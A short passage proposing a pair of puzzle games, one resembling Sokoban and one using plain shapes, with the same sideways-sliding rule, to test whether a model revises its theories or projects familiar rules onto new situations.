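A pair of games with the same rules could show how far a model still depends on analogies. In both, objects would slide sideways when pushed, but one game would look like Sokoban and the other would use plain shapes that resemble no known game. A model that revises its theories well should need only a few more actions in the Sokoban version than in the other, to learn that the boxes don't move as expected. A model that projects familiar rules onto the game would keep trying to push the boxes straight ahead, like the robot arm that reached for a bottle's old position. A model that played both versions correctly from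 the first move would probably have seen the rule before.
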